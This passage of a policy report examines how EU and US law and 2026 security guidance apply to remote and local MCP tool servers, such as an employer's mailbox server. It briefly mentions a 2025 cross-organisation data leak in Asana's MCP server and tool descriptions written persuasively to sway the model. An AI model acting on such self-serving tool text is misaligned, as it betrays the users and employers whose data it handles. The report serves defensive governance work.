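The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers remote tool servers much more directly because its duties depend on who handles personal data. When an employer connects a remote mailbox server, the employer is normally the controller, which decides why and how the data is used. The server's operator is normally a processor, which acts on the employer's instructions.

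The employer and the operator need a contract that limits what the operator may do with the mail. The contract must also require the operator to allow audits, including inspections, and to provide the information needed to demonstrate compliance. This requirement is the strongest existing legal basis for examining a remote server, although the right belongs to the employer, not the public. A large operator may offer only a standard audit report, and a small employer may have little power to insist on more.

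The operator also needs the employer's authorisation before another processor handles the data. In the invented audit, the tool server sent the words from failed searches to an error-reporting company. If those words included a person's name, the operator would have to tell the employer about that company, and the employer could object.

The plumber also has the right to ask the employer what data it holds about him. The employer must state in its privacy notice who receives such data, at least by category.

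A data breach at a remote server can affect many customers at once. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) describes a May 2025 flaw in the MCP server of Asana, a work-management software company. The flaw let data cross between organisations and affected up to 1,000 of them. Under the GDPR, a processor that discovers a breach of personal data must tell the controllers without undue delay.

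A publisher that supplies only the code of a local server and receives no data from it is normally neither a controller nor a processor. That can change if the publisher adds usage reporting that includes personal data.

### United States

No US federal statute appears to set disclosure duties specifically for tool servers. Federal law requires makers of internet-connected medical devices to provide a software bill of materials (SBOM), but it does not require one for software in general.

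From 2022, US federal agencies were supposed to collect statements from software producers confirming that they followed secure development practices. The Office of Management and Budget withdrew that policy in January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05. Agencies now decide for themselves, according to risk, whether to require such a statement or a software bill of materials (SBOM). A company that sells a mailbox server to two agencies may therefore have to disclose much more to one than to the other.

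The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, for instance by promising to keep no copies of their mail and then keeping them. A voluntary disclosure record therefore has some legal force once a business publishes it. The rule may also encourage vague wording, because a company that says nothing about copies makes no false promise.

In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on technical standards for AI agents and published a concept paper on how software and AI agents should identify themselves and receive permissions. Neither creates legal duties. Better identity standards could help a mailbox server check who is calling it, but an employer would still need to know who maintains the server.

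### What the official guidance recommends

Three documents from 2026 advise organisations that use agents. The NSA wrote one specifically about MCP. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with security agencies from the United States (including the NSA), Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, covers agents in general. The Australian Signals Directorate's notice (2026) gives its first publication date as 1 May.

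The third document is the paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include staff of Anthropic, Google, IBM and Cisco. The group's board approved it in January 2026, but it is still marked as a draft. The paper predates the July 2026 revision of MCP, so its description of sessions is out of date for servers that have adopted that revision.

| Point | NSA | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Coalition for Secure AI |
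|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a server | Supported projects, with the strictest available code audit | Trusted sources and current versions | Approved servers with documented security reviews |
| Keeping track | Inventory with versions, patch history and known problems | Registry of components; approved list of tools and versions | Inventory with each server's version, owner and purpose |
| SBOMs | No specific advice | Points buyers to US guidance | Publishers should provide them with signatures |
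| Private data | Prefer a local instance of the server | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Protection should match the type of deployment |
| Isolation | Operating-system limits and filtered outgoing traffic | Separate high-risk agents from other systems | Sandboxes, since containers alone are a weak boundary |

All three recommend that employers keep a list of approved components and give agents as little access as possible. They differ most on private data. Taken literally, the advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would keep agents out of most staff mailboxes, because ordinary work mail is often sensitive. The NSA allows such uses and recommends a local server to reduce leaks.

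A local server keeps data away from a remote publisher but may run with all of the user's permissions. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore considers local servers suitable for development and personal use, but warns that they may not be isolated enough for sensitive business data. An employer could address both concerns by running the mailbox server on a separate machine it controls, giving the server a token with limited permissions, and allowing connections only to the mail provider and approved hosts.

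The international guide also recommends a consistent format for tool descriptions that avoids persuasive language. This is one of the few official recommendations about text written for the model, and it would discourage the self-serving descriptions discussed earlier. The guide doesn't specify a format or explain what counts as persuasive.

Other advice leaves similar gaps. The NSA tells organisations to prefer supported projects but doesn't set criteria for support, such as a maximum time for fixing flaws. It also suggests scanners for finding vulnerable servers without giving their error rates. The Coalition for Secure AI writes that publishers "must" provide signatures and SBOMs, but it can't compel them, and its paper doesn't cover legal compliance. An employer that follows all three documents would still have to decide what evidence to accept from a publisher that refuses an audit.

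### Three publishers of the same server

Suppose three publishers supply local versions of the same mailbox server in the EU. A volunteer shares it as free open-source software, a mail company includes it with its paid service, and an assistant's vendor builds it into its desktop application.

| Rules | Volunteer | Mail company | Assistant's vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably no duties | Manufacturer's duties | Manufacturer's duties for the whole application, including the server |
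| AI Act, if the server is part of a high-risk system | Exempt from the written agreement | Written agreement with the system's provider | Provider's duties if it supplies the high-risk system |
| GDPR | Normally none from publishing code alone | Normally a processor when it handles an employer's mail | Normally a processor if its own service receives the mail |
| US federal rules | No specific disclosure duty | Contract terms and the ban on deception | Contract terms and the ban on deception |

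If the volunteer also runs a remote version that receives other people's mail, the GDPR can apply even if they earn nothing, and they may need contracts with employers. Charging for the service may also count as commercial activity, although the act's limits on remote processing still matter.

Giving its local server away doesn't exempt the mail company from the Cyber Resilience Act, because the server supports a paid service. If the company offers only a remote server for other companies' assistants, it may fall outside the act but still be subject to the GDPR. Two of its customers could therefore receive different information about the same three tools.

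The assistant's vendor is responsible for any server it builds into the product. Its duties to users who add a third-party server themselves are less clear. If the vendor only lists a remote server's address, it may have no product duties for that server. If it commercially supplies a local server as a package, it could count as a distributor and have to check the CE marking, contact details and support date.

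### Who should carry the duties

A volunteer may stop maintaining a free mailbox server if the law requires risk assessments, audits and years of support. This could make users less safe, because they may keep running the old version without fixes, as many do with Anthropic's archived servers.

The Cyber Resilience Act is largely consistent with this argument, since it exempts non-commercial software. But the exemption is based on the publisher's business, even though the danger depends mostly on what the server can reach. A volunteer's mailbox server can hold the same token as a company's, which would let it read the same medical letters and send the same messages to a thief.

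Duties could instead increase with a server's access. The NSA already recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A weather server might then have to disclose only its publisher's name and its tool definitions. A mailbox server that can search but not send messages might also have to disclose its token's permissions, and one with `send_message` might need an independent audit before an employer connects it.

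Access alone is an imperfect measure of risk, because a harmless-looking server for fetching web pages can be dangerous when combined with other tools. Publishers would also have a reason to understate their server's access. The category should therefore depend on the token and tools that the employer connects, which the publisher can't know in advance.

Hosts can do some of the work more easily than volunteer publishers can, such as comparing fingerprints and warning users about unsupported servers. One host can run these checks for thousands of publishers, which costs far less than having each volunteer build them. But if hosts became liable for every server, they would probably block those without an expensive audit, which would remove volunteers from their directories even though no law had banned them.

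Commercial deployers, such as employers, choose the token and benefit from the server, so they should pay for audits when the access is sensitive. EU law allows organisations to set stricter requirements for the products they buy or use, so an employer can already demand a full disclosure record. Small charities may lack the staff or money to do this. The EU's act allows voluntary security attestation programmes for open-source software, which users, companies or public bodies could finance. If the Commission sets one up, several charities could share the cost of assessing the volunteer's mailbox server.

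The volunteer should still have to be truthful. A short record with the tool definitions, the permissions the server needs and a statement that no support is promised would take little time to write, and software could generate much of it.
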